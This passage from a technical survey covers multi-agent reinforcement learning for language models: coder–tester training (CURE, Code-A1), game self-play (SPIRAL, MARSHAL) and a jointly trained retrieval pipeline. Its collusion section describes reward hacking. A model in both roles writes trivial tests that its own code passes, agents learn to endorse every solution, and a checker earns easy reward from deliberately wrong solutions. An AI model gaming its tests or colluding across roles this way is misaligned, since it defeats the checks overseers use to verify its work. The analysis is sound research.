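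If every correct program passes the test, the test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails the test, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it. This rule takes the product in the formula over only the correct programs, which matches the explanation that Wang, Yang and colleagues give. The published formula takes it over all the programs, which would make the product zero whenever any program is wrong.

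### Four programs and three tests

Take the problem of cutting a list into three parts again. Suppose the model writes four programs:

- A tries every way of cutting the list.
- B adds the first number to the two smallest of the others, which is also correct.
- C adds the three smallest numbers, forgetting that the first part must start with the first number in the list.
- D adds the first three numbers.

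Suppose also that the problem has four ground-truth tests, and that the model writes three tests of its own:

| Program | Ground-truth tests passed | List 4, 3, 2, 1; answer 7 | List 1, 2, 3; answer 7 | List 2, 3, 4, 1; answer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C (wrong) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward for the test** | | **+2** | **0** | **−1** |

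Programs A, B, C and D earn rewards of 4, 4, 3 and 1, which GRPO converts into advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. Training makes A and B more likely and D less likely, while C's probability stays about the same.

Both correct programs pass the test with the list 4, 3, 2, 1 and both wrong ones fail it, so it earns 2 points. The test with the answer 9 is wrong, and it loses a point because D passes it.

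The test with the list 1, 2, 3 has the wrong expected answer. It should be 6, so every program fails the test. Its reward is 0 because it doesn't change the ranking of the programs. With the correct answer, every program would pass and the reward would still be 0. GRPO compares tests with each other, so rewards of 2, 0 and −1 become advantages of +1.34, −0.27 and −1.07. The test with reward 0 therefore becomes slightly less likely. If all the other tests in the group had negative rewards, it would become more likely.

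The formula fails when all the sampled programs are wrong. There is then no correct program to expose a faulty test, and a product with no terms is 1 by convention, so a test that rejects everything would earn the highest possible reward. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) avoids this with a later method called CoVer, which rewards a test according to how closely its results track the share of ground-truth tests that each program passes. A test that gives every program the same result earns nothing, even if no program is fully correct.

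### What CURE needs to know in advance

CURE needs ground-truth tests for every training problem but no reference solutions. Wang, Yang and colleagues used 4,500 of the easier programming-contest problems in the CodeContests collection. The ground-truth tests determine the coder's whole reward and which programs count as correct when the algorithm scores the generated tests. Liang and colleagues point out that training without reference code can still rely on reference supervision.

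Errors in the ground-truth tests therefore carry over to the tester. If a generated test catches a bug that all the ground-truth tests miss, the algorithm counts the buggy program as correct and treats the generated test as faulty.

### Results and ablations

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 14 billion parameters for 350 steps. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model that reasons at length before answering, for 50 steps. The table shows averages over five benchmarks before and after training. "After selection" is the accuracy when the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests and submits the program that passes the most tests. They call this best-of-N, a term that elsewhere can mean counting a success if any of the N attempts is right.

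| Starting model | Correct tests | Correct programs | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

The paper's headline gains of 5.3 percentage points in code accuracy and 9.0 points in best-of-N are averages over the 7B and 14B models. The code accuracy results come from 16 evaluation runs and have small standard errors, but the best-of-N results come from one run per benchmark.

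The 4B model improved much less as a coder, probably because it was already strong. For this model, the researchers changed the test reward to favour short reasoning. A good test gained reward if its reasoning was shorter than the median for good tests and lost reward if it was longer. This cut the tester's average output to 64.8% of its previous length.

Most of the 7B model's gain as a coder probably comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on the ground-truth tests. Nunez and Najafirad trained the same starting model for the same number of steps without a tester, and its average rose from 30.2% to 33.5%, close to CURE's 34.5%. Their own method, CoVer, reached 35.9%. The comparison with CURE is approximate, because some evaluation sets differ slightly, and two runs of CoVer at this size differed by 0.6 points. Adding the tester increased CoVer's training compute from 46 to 72 GPU-hours.

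The tester matters more when the model has to choose among its own programs. In CURE's ablations, which used the 14B model on one benchmark, training only the coder didn't make the model's tests more accurate, and the model did worse after selection. Replacing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on positively rewarded outputs also gave worse results.

Another ablation gave a test a reward of 1 if every correct program passed it and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on whether wrong programs fail, so a trivial test can earn the maximum. With this reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones after training, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with the full reward.

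Nunez and Najafirad call this drift towards easy tests "permissiveness collapse". In their example, the problem is to count the sequences of $N$ positive whole numbers whose product is $M$. All 16 sampled programs passed the test with $N = M = 1$, where the answer is 1, although half of them were wrong. Only one of the eight wrong programs passed the test with $N = 3$ and $M = 12$, where the answer is 18.

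Even varied tests can be too shallow to expose a bug. In another example, a program was supposed to copy one list into another but instead made both names refer to the same list. The bug appears only if a test copies a list, changes either the original or the copy, and then reads the other. None of the 16 selected tests did this, so the program passed all of them, but it failed four of the eight ground-truth tests.

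A trained tester can also supply the reward for another model. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps on tests written by their 4B model, and the gains were similar to those from ground-truth tests. Training the 14B model this way needed no labels, but the 4B model had itself been trained with ground-truth tests. Using the 4B model's tests to choose among programs written by GPT-4o-mini gave an average accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 48.3% using GPT-4o-mini's own tests.

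### Collusion between two roles with the same weights

In CURE, the generated tests never affect the coder's reward. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that if tests did affect that reward, a model playing both roles could write trivial tests, pass them as the coder, and gain more reward from passing than it loses for weak testing. They call this self-collusion. Self-collusion is easier if the tester can see the program, because it can then pick inputs that the program already handles. Hiding the program makes collusion harder, but the tester then writes general tests that may miss a particular program's bug.

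The strength of this incentive depends on how training assigns credit. If a test receives part of the coder's reward, writing a trivial test directly increases the tester's reward. If the algorithm compares each test only with other tests, as GRPO normally does, the tester gains no reward from the coder's success. Collusion could then arise only indirectly, through habits that the two roles share.

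Wang, Yan and colleagues did not measure collusion. Their comparison model played both roles, but it could not see the programs when it wrote tests. Related methods provide some evidence of collusion, such as the CoMAS agents that learned to endorse every solution. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains one model to solve problems and compare its own solutions, describes a different exploit, in which the model can earn easy rewards as the checker by writing obviously wrong solutions.

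*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to separate weights. It trains one model in both roles and lets the tester see the programs. Only the dataset's own tests score the programs, and a reference solution checks the generated tests, so the coder gains nothing from a weak tester. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, rose from 28.6% to 37.0%. Separate rewards may therefore matter more than separate weights, but they require trusted tests and a trusted solution.

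### How Code-A1 sets two models against each other

Code-A1 trains a separate coder and tester, both starting from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model. The coder gets a higher reward when its programs pass the generated tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when they fail. The tester gains nothing by helping the coder, so Code-A1 lets it read the program it tests.

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) had already trained two opposed models in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, but their tester received only the problem as input. Its reward was the fraction of sampled programs that failed at least one valid test, so four failing programs out of six gave a reward of 4/6. Like Code-A1, their method uses reference solutions instead of ground-truth tests.

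For each problem, Code-A1's coder writes eight programs. The tester reads each program and writes eight sets of five tests for it. Code-A1 then runs the reference solution on every test input and replaces any wrong answer the tester predicted with the correct one. A corrected test still counts against the tester as invalid, but the coder's program has to pass it.

This check matters because seeing a program can make tests worse. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites a finding that tests written after the code tend to copy its faults. Those tests caught 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently.

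The tester's reward is

$$R_T = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1}{2}$$

where $V$ is the share of its tests that are valid, $P_{\text{new}}$ is the share of its tests that the program passes, and $P_{\text{old}}$ is the program's pass rate on tests that defeated the coder earlier in training. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5. The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the old and new tests. If there are no old tests for the problem, the fraction becomes $1 - P_{\text{new}}$ and the coder's reward is its pass rate on the new tests.

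For example, suppose a program passes 80% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, and four of the five new tests are valid. The tester gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. If the other sets of tests for that program are equally hard, the coder gets 0.6.

GRPO compares only sets of tests written for the same program, so $P_{\text{old}}$ is the same for all of them and cancels out. Including it mainly halves the weight of difficulty relative to validity.

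The old tests come from a record called the Mistake Book. The training system adds a test when a program fails it and removes it once the coder has passed it often enough. The record affects the rewards, but neither agent can read it. Training still treats each problem as a separate interaction, although the reward for one attempt depends on earlier failures.

### New failures, and what Code-A1 gains

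Giving the coder and tester opposed aims creates problems. A tester rewarded only for making programs fail gets no reward for predicting correct answers, while one rewarded only for valid tests can write trivial ones. If the tests are so hard that every program fails them all, GRPO gives the coder nothing to learn from.

Wang, Yan and colleagues tested both extremes of $\alpha$ on the 1.5B model. They scored each tester by multiplying the accuracy of its tests by the share of planted bugs that the valid tests caught. The tester trained with the balanced reward scored 7.14. With $\alpha$ at 0, so that only difficulty counted, the score fell to 3.94 and training became unstable. With $\alpha$ at 1, the tester converged on trivial tests.

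The coder can also reintroduce old bugs while it adapts to the latest tests. Without the Mistake Book, its accuracy on the HumanEval+ programming problems fell from 72.7% to 69.7%.

A weak tester may receive almost no reward because it never finds a test that breaks a program. Xu and colleagues had this problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They first rewarded it for any correct test. Once about 75% of its tests were correct, they rewarded only tests that the reference solution passed and a wrong program failed.

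Code-A1 had the highest average score on three coding benchmarks at every model size, but the margins were small:

| Model size | Untrained | Fixed tests | One model, programs hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3B | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7B | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Wang, Yan and colleagues describe the fixed tests as human-annotated, but the tests come from KodCode, whose title calls it a synthetic dataset. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how Code-A1 compares with tests written by people.

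Letting the tester see the program seems to matter more than giving the coder and tester separate weights. When the researchers hid the programs from Code-A1's tester, the 1.5B coder's average fell to 55.0%, slightly below the single model's average under the same restriction. Separate weights may still make it safe to show the tester the program, but none of these experiments tests that.

Code-A1's tester improved more at writing correct tests than at finding bugs. With five tests per problem, its tests were correct more often than the single model's at all three model sizes, but they caught slightly fewer planted bugs. The tester did learn some specific attacks. For example, one program was supposed to list every distinct set of three numbers with a given sum, but it could list the same set more than once. The fixed tests missed this bug. After training, the tester wrote the input −2, 1,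 1, 1, 1, whose repeated 1s exposed it.

Most of the benefit remained when the tester stopped adapting. A 1.5B coder trained on a fixed set of tests from Code-A1's tester reached 56.8%, versus 57.0% when both models trained together. The main product of joint training may therefore be a better set of tests, which a developer could reuse without keeping the tester.

Code-A1's 7B coder also scored higher than CURE's 14B model, 70.7% against 68.1%, but it started from a different model, one already specialised in programming that scored 68.4% before this training.

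## Self-play on competitive games: SPIRAL and MARSHAL

Code-A1 sets a coder and a tester against each other, but it needs a reference solution for every problem. In a board or card game, the rules determine who won, so a program can compute the reward without a reference solution.

A two-player game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so their rewards satisfy $R_0 + R_1 = 0$. A win usually gives +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Debate before a judge is also zero-sum, but the judge can pick the wrong winner.

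Self-play keeps the opponent evenly matched with the model, because the opponent is a copy that improves whenever training improves the model. The model therefore wins about half the time. If it always lost to a much stronger player, or always beat a weaker one, it would get the same reward every time and have nothing to learn from.

### How SPIRAL works

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three text-based games:

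- Tic-Tac-Toe, in which both players see the whole board.
- Kuhn Poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player holds one hidden card and can bet or fold. A game consists of several hands.
- Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade goods such as wood and gold. Each player has private values for the goods, so a trade can benefit both, but the final reward is still zero-sum.

A single policy plays both sides of the game. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. Rewards come only at the end of the game. A version of REINFORCE applies each player's reward to everything that player wrote, so after a decisive game the winner's text generally becomes more likely and the loser's less likely.

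Each game is one interaction. Within a game of Kuhn Poker, a player can look back at earlier hands, and one model cited its opponent's earlier kings when considering a bet. But the opponent is a copy of the player, so the player has little to learn about it, and each new game starts with no record of previous ones.

### Why each seat needs its own baseline

Many games favour one seat, often the first player's. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and player $p$. After each game, it updates the baseline and computes the advantage:

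$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p, \qquad A = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.95, the baseline is a running average of recent results from that seat.

Suppose the first player wins 80% of games and loses nearly all the rest. Its average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and the second player's is −0.6. A common baseline for both seats would be 0, because the two rewards always cancel. The possible advantages are:

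| Result | Common baseline | First player, own baseline | Second player, own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +1 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Draw | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Loss | −1 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

In ten typical games, the common baseline gives the first player's text an advantage of +1 eight times and −1 twice. The update therefore mostly reinforces the first player's text, including poor moves in games that player was likely to win anyway, and mostly suppresses the second player's. The model learns nothing from a draw, even though a draw is a good result for the second player. With separate baselines, the advantages in each seat add up to zero, and an unexpected win counts four times as much as an expected one.

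The choice of baseline affects how noisy the updates are but not their average direction, as with MADA-RL's critics. In this example, the average squared advantage is 1 with the common baseline and 0.64 with separate ones. If the first player won 95% of the time, it would still be 1 with the common baseline but 0.19 with separate ones.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found that this noise could ruin training. When they removed the baselines, which in a zero-sum game amounts to using a common baseline of 0, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it eventually wrote only its move. At around step 150, its accuracy on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%. With separate baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The experiment doesn't show why the noisier updates led to empty reasoning in particular.

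Running averages work less well with many games. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a language model write 26 new games and varied their rules, board sizes and notation, which gave 336 variants including those of SPIRAL's three games. Training visits each variant only a few times, so a running average for each variant and seat is often out of date. They replaced it with

$$b = \frac{n\,\bar{y} + \kappa\, m}{n + \kappa}$$

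where $\bar{y}$ is the average result of the $n$ other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch. The term $m$ is a prediction from the game's features, fitted to earlier batches, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. For example, if four other plays average +0.5, the prediction is +0.1 and $\kappa$ is 4, the baseline is +0.3. The new method also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it reached an average of 64.9% on 13 reasoning tests, compared with 62.7% for SPIRAL's baselines on the same games. Runs with SPIRAL's baselines typically peaked within the first 40 steps and then fell well below their starting point.

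### SPIRAL's results

The table shows how often different models beat Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model. Training covered the first three games but not the last three.

| Model | Tic-Tac-Toe | Kuhn Poker | Negotiation | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% | – | – | – |
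| Instruction-tuned model | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
| SPIRAL, all three games | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

SPIRAL's gain over the base model is large, but the base model played worse than random at Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker, probably because many of its moves were invalid. Even a model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe won 97.6% of its Pig Dice games. The instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% over the six games, close to SPIRAL's 59.5%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to follow the rules and the required format.

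SPIRAL's main claim is about tests unrelated to games. Liu, Yu and colleagues averaged scores on six maths tests and two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They also compared SPIRAL with training a model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
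| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Kuhn Poker alone brought the 4B model to 43.4%, so the other two games added only about one point.

To explain the transfer, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Both habits became more common in games during training, but this doesn't show that the games caused the better maths scores.

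Self-play also did better than training against fixed opponents. Models that trained against random moves collapsed, and those that trained against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite improved at first and then levelled off. The win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, which Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret as exploiting the opponent's fixed weaknesses. In self-play, the model won 51–52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, but this is weak evidence of progress because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half. Self-play's larger gains on the reasoning tests are stronger evidence.

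### How MARSHAL adds cooperation and credit for each turn

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker but replaced the negotiation game with a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, so they have to give hints and interpret their partner's. Each correctly played card earns both players a point. Training started from Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason at length.

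Because points arrive during a game of Hanabi, MARSHAL can credit turns separately. For each turn $k$, it adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, then subtracts the average of these sums for the same seat $p$:

$$R_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} r_j, \qquad A_k = R_k - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{R}^p)$$

Suppose a player scores 1, 0 and 1 points on three turns. The sums from each turn onward are 2, 1 and 1. If the average for that seat is 1.2, the advantages are +0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. An advantage based on the total score would be the same for all three turns, so the last two would be credited for a card played on the first. The formula is still crude, since the third turn scored a point but has a negative advantage because fewer points remain to be won late in a game.

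The order of summing and normalizing matters. An earlier version of GRPO with step-by-step rewards normalizes each reward before adding them up. If $m$ is the average reward per turn, subtracting it from every reward changes the sum from $R_k$ to $R_k - (K-k+1)\,m$, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation. The advantage then depends on how many turns remain, so a win in five turns can get a smaller advantage than the same win in three.

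In Tic-Tac-Toe, the result comes only at the end, so all of a player's turns get the same game reward. Their total rewards differ only by small bonuses for valid formatting and short responses.

Taking the average separately for each seat has the same purpose as SPIRAL's baselines, but removing this step from MARSHAL had milder effects than removing the baselines from SPIRAL. Without it, a model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe did better at that game when moving first (82.7 instead of 75.3, where 100 is optimal play) but worse at Connect Four, which it hadn't trained on. The effect was small for a model trained on Hanabi, where both seats tend to score about the same.

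### MARSHAL's results

Yuan and colleagues tested their models on harder games related to the training games. The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi. The same training raised an 8B model's score from 7.3 to 53.9 on Leduc Hold'em and from 4.6 to 37.3 on the harder Hanabi. When they trained the 4B model on the same games with SPIRAL's advantage calculation, it scored 5.5 instead of 36.8 on the harder Hanabi.

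They then put the models, without further training, into two existing multi-agent systems. In MAD, agents argue for opposing answers, and in AutoGen they work together. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths and question-answering tests.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 60.7% | 63.8% | 62.8% |
| MAD | 72.5% | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| AutoGen | 79.1% | 80.1% | 82.2% |

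MARSHAL beat SPIRAL only when several agents worked on a question, which fits the idea that MARSHAL teaches models to interact. An analysis of failures in MAD also fits this idea. Failures such as ignoring another agent's message or drifting from the task fell by 11.5%, while problems such as bad formatting and repetition fell by about 7%.

Other details weaken this evidence. The largest reported gain, 10 points on the AIME maths competition, is three more problems out of 30. Yuan and colleagues suggest that competitive games help most in competitive systems and cooperative games in cooperative ones, but the models trained only on Kuhn Poker and only on Hanabi had the same average in AutoGen, 81.5%, though leaving Hanabi out of the combined training did lower that average from 82.2% to 80.3%. Training also rewarded short responses, and the tests cut off outputs at 8,192 tokens, so some of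 the gain may come from finishing more answers within the limit.

Models trained against fixed opponents did worse on other games than models trained by self-play. A model trained on Tic-Tac-Toe against a search program scored 88.0 at that game when moving first, compared with 75.3 after self-play, though the test opponents included the program it had trained against. It scored 20.4 at Connect Four, compared with 30.7 after self-play, and 34.9 at the small version of Hanabi, compared with 50.5.

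The Kuhn Poker model trained against an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, scored 0 on all five other games. This looks like a broader failure than overfitting, perhaps a failure to produce valid moves. An equilibrium strategy is also an unusual training opponent, because many ways of playing earn the same average result against it.

### Do games teach general reasoning?

Higher test scores after training on games may not mean that the model reasons better. The starting score may have been too low, for example because the scoring program missed correct answers that the model put in the wrong place. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning on maths. Standard scoring programs, some of which look for an answer inside a box, measured an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests in other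 subjects. A program that also recognised answers stated in ordinary text measured a gain of only 4.0 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, almost none of the gain came from formatting. Similarly, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven reinforcement learning papers, which showed that the starting scores reported in those papers were substantially too low.

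Lyu didn't test models trained on games, but game training can teach the same formatting habit, because a move counts only if the game program can parse it. Two facts limit this explanation of SPIRAL's gain. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers gave the base model worked examples, which probably showed it the expected format. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate boxed moves without reasoning, its average score fell from 45.5% to 28.8%. So format alone doesn't produce the gain, although this training also taught the model to answer without reasoning.

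An independent run of SPIRAL's code produced a smaller improvement. For *STRATAGEM* (2026), Feng, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with it and measured the model on the same eight tests. The average score rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 10.5 in the SPIRAL paper. The score didn't change on the 2024 AIME and fell from 50% to 45% on AMC-23, another maths competition. These two tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so single scores are noisy.

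Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning doesn't distinguish general methods from tricks that work in one game. STRATAGEM has GPT-4 read the reasoning and changes the advantage to

$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi + \beta\,\psi$$

Here $\varphi$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for abstract, structured reasoning. The term $\psi$ is between −1 and 1 and is higher if the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. In the main experiments, $\beta$ is 0.2, so a win with an advantage of +1.6, $\varphi$ of 0.5 and $\psi$ of 1 would have its advantage reduced to +1.0.

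As a side effect, the first term shrinks penalties as well as rewards. A loss with an advantage of −1.6 keeps its full penalty if the reasoning was abstract, but has none if the reasoning was entirely specific to the game. The first term therefore favours abstract reasoning only if that reasoning wins more often than usual. The second term rewards good reasoning directly, whatever the result.

STRATAGEM averaged 43.3% on the eight tests, or 40.8% without the second term. The higher score is well above the 37.5% from the new run of SPIRAL but slightly below the 44.5% that SPIRAL reported. STRATAGEM also relies on a stronger model's judgement, so the rules of the game no longer supply the whole reward.

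GameSmith tests more directly whether training on games helps more than training on other reasoning tasks. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B either play SPIRAL's three games or solve ordinary reasoning problems, then trained smaller models on the same amount of text from each. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.6% with the games and 60.8% with the problems, so SPIRAL's games helped this model no more than the problems did. Games do have the practical advantage of needing no annotated answers. GameSmith's new games gave a somewhat better result, 62.5%. Self-play on SPIRAL's games after this training added only 0.2 to 1.9 points across four models.

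SPIRAL's gains depend heavily on the starting model. It added about 10 points to the two Qwen base models but only 2.0 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In GameSmith's experiments, SPIRAL's games didn't help Mistral-Nemo, whose average was 43.1% at first, 42.7% after imitation and 42.9% after self-play. Training on ordinary reasoning problems raised the same model to 53.7%, so it still had room to improve.

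Some Qwen models even improve when the rewards contain no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

Researchers disagree about the reason. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test problems before, because it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that the official chat format sharply lowers the base models' scores, so training may partly recover ability that the format had hidden. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns that small changes to the prompt can shift these models' starting scores. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests more generally that a prompt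 can bring out useful behaviour a model already has, and that some of the random updates then reinforce it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that such effects don't explain SPIRAL, because training against random opponents didn't help. But the reward in those games still depends on how the model plays, so it isn't random. A better control would keep self-play and assign the wins by coin toss. In SPIRAL's favour, the 4B model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 6.2% to 13.3%, whereas the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on that test. Overall, the evidence suggests that self-play helps some models use abilities they already have. There is much weaker evidence that games teach a general skill that other training would not.

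### Training one seat, a team or both sides

Games with more than two players raise the question of which seats the learning model should occupy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three games in which a hidden minority tries to avoid detection. In Werewolves, for example, the villagers have to find two werewolves among them by discussing and voting. The model first imitated winning players, which brought its win rate against Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, to 56.7% on the training games and 39.7% on three unseen games. The researchers then used GRPO in three ways:

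| Seats that learn | Other players | Training games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat | Frozen teammates, Gemma opponents | 81.1% (step 180) | 54.4% (step 180) |
| A whole team | Gemma opponents | 80.3% (step 180) | 46.7% (step 120) |
| Both teams (self-play) | None | 68.6% (step 40) | 42.8% (step 40) |

Self-play did comparably well at first but collapsed near step 90, when the model began writing until it reached the length limit. Restarting the run didn't help. All twelve runs in which only one player learned finished without collapsing, probably because the other players stay the same, so the best response to them doesn't change during training.

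The evidence that training one seat generalizes better to unseen games is weaker than the evidence that it is more stable. A second single-seat run reached a 51.4% win rate on unseen games at step 60, then fell to 38.1% by step 180, below the whole-team result. Ten runs with smaller batches averaged 45.8% after 240 steps. In the main run, 60 further steps raised the win rate on the training games to 85.6% but lowered it on the unseen games to 44.7%.

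Training against a fixed opponent worked here, which seems to contradict SPIRAL and MARSHAL, but He and colleagues also found some overfitting to that opponent. They tested the model on all six games against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training. As part of the majority, the model had learned to coordinate votes and share information, and its win rate against the new opponent rose from 40.8% to 57.2%. As a hidden player, it had learned to tell fewer outright lies and to more often accuse players it knew were innocent. This raised its win rate against Gemma from 51.9% to 74.4%, but against Qwen3.8-27B it stayed at 37.5%.

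## A retrieval pipeline trained as a team: MMOA-RAG

The agents in a retrieval pipeline have different jobs, but they work towards one answer and succeed or fail together. This differs from a game, where the players have similar jobs and the rules decide who won.

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model answer questions from documents it was not trained on. A search program called a *retriever* finds related passages in a collection such as Wikipedia, and the model reads them before answering. Developers can update the collection without retraining the model.

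Many pipelines add steps around the search, such as a model that rewrites the question into better search queries or one that discards unhelpful passages. Developers often tune each step on its own examples, which can misalign the steps. A model trained on human relevance labels learns to keep on-topic passages, which may not contain the answer. A rewriter trained to imitate good rewrites gets no feedback from the retriever's results. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, point out that a bad rewrite still leads to an answer, but the answer is weaker and there is no trace of where the loss occurred.

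*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMOA-RAG, which instead treats the pipeline's steps as a team of agents and trains them on the quality of the final answer.

### One question through the pipeline

One test question asks about the conference in which the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team plays, and what its name was from 1988 to 1996. It is a *multi-hop* question, because answering it takes two facts: the team's conference (America East) and that conference's earlier name (the North Atlantic Conference). The trained pipeline handled it as follows:

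1. The query rewriter wrote two sub-questions. One asked for the team's current conference and the other for the "name of the conference from 1988 to 1996".
2. The retriever fetched five passages for each sub-question.
3. The selector kept only one of the ten, a passage on the America East Conference that gives its former names.
4. The generator read the question and that passage, and answered "North Atlantic Conference".

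Before joint training, the rewriter wrote only the first sub-question. All ten retrieved passages were about Vermont or its teams, and none contained the answer. The selector kept eight of them, and the generator answered "Yankee Conference", the league of the university's former football team.

The correct answer was partly luck. The rewriter writes both sub-questions before any search, so the second one couldn't include the conference's name. The retriever had to match it mostly on the dates, and it also returned passages on four unrelated conferences. The selector then dropped the passages that connect Vermont to America East, so the generator had no evidence that mentioned Vermont.

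### What each agent sees, does and earns

The retriever stays fixed, and the other three parts are agents:

| Agent | Sees | May write | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | The question | Any text, as one or more sub-questions | −0.5 for more than four sub-questions |
| Selector | The question and ten passages | Only passage numbers, the word "Document" and commas | −1 for repeating a passage or breaking the format |
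| Generator | The question and the selected passages | Any text | −0.5 for an answer that is too long |

Every agent receives the full F1 score of the final answer, plus its own penalty if it has one. F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the known answer. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the known answer, and $R$ is the share of the known answer's words that appear in the answer, then

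$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The wrong answer "Yankee Conference" has an F1 of 0.4 when the known answer is "North Atlantic Conference". (Both leave out "the", which scoring programs usually ignore.) One of the wrong answer's two words matches, so $P$ is 1/2, and it contains one of the three known words, so $R$ is 1/3. The correct but incomplete answer "North Atlantic" would score 0.8. F1 gives the agents a more gradual signal than a reward of 0 or 1, but it also rewards wrong answers that share a word with the right one.

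### Warm start and joint training

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of each job, so that it would follow the instructions and have less to explore. The rewriter's examples came from an earlier project on query rewriting, and the generator's were the known answers. For the selector, they used a crude rule that counted a passage as useful if it shared any significant word with the question or its answer. That rule may explain why the selector kept eight of the ten Vermont passages before joint training.

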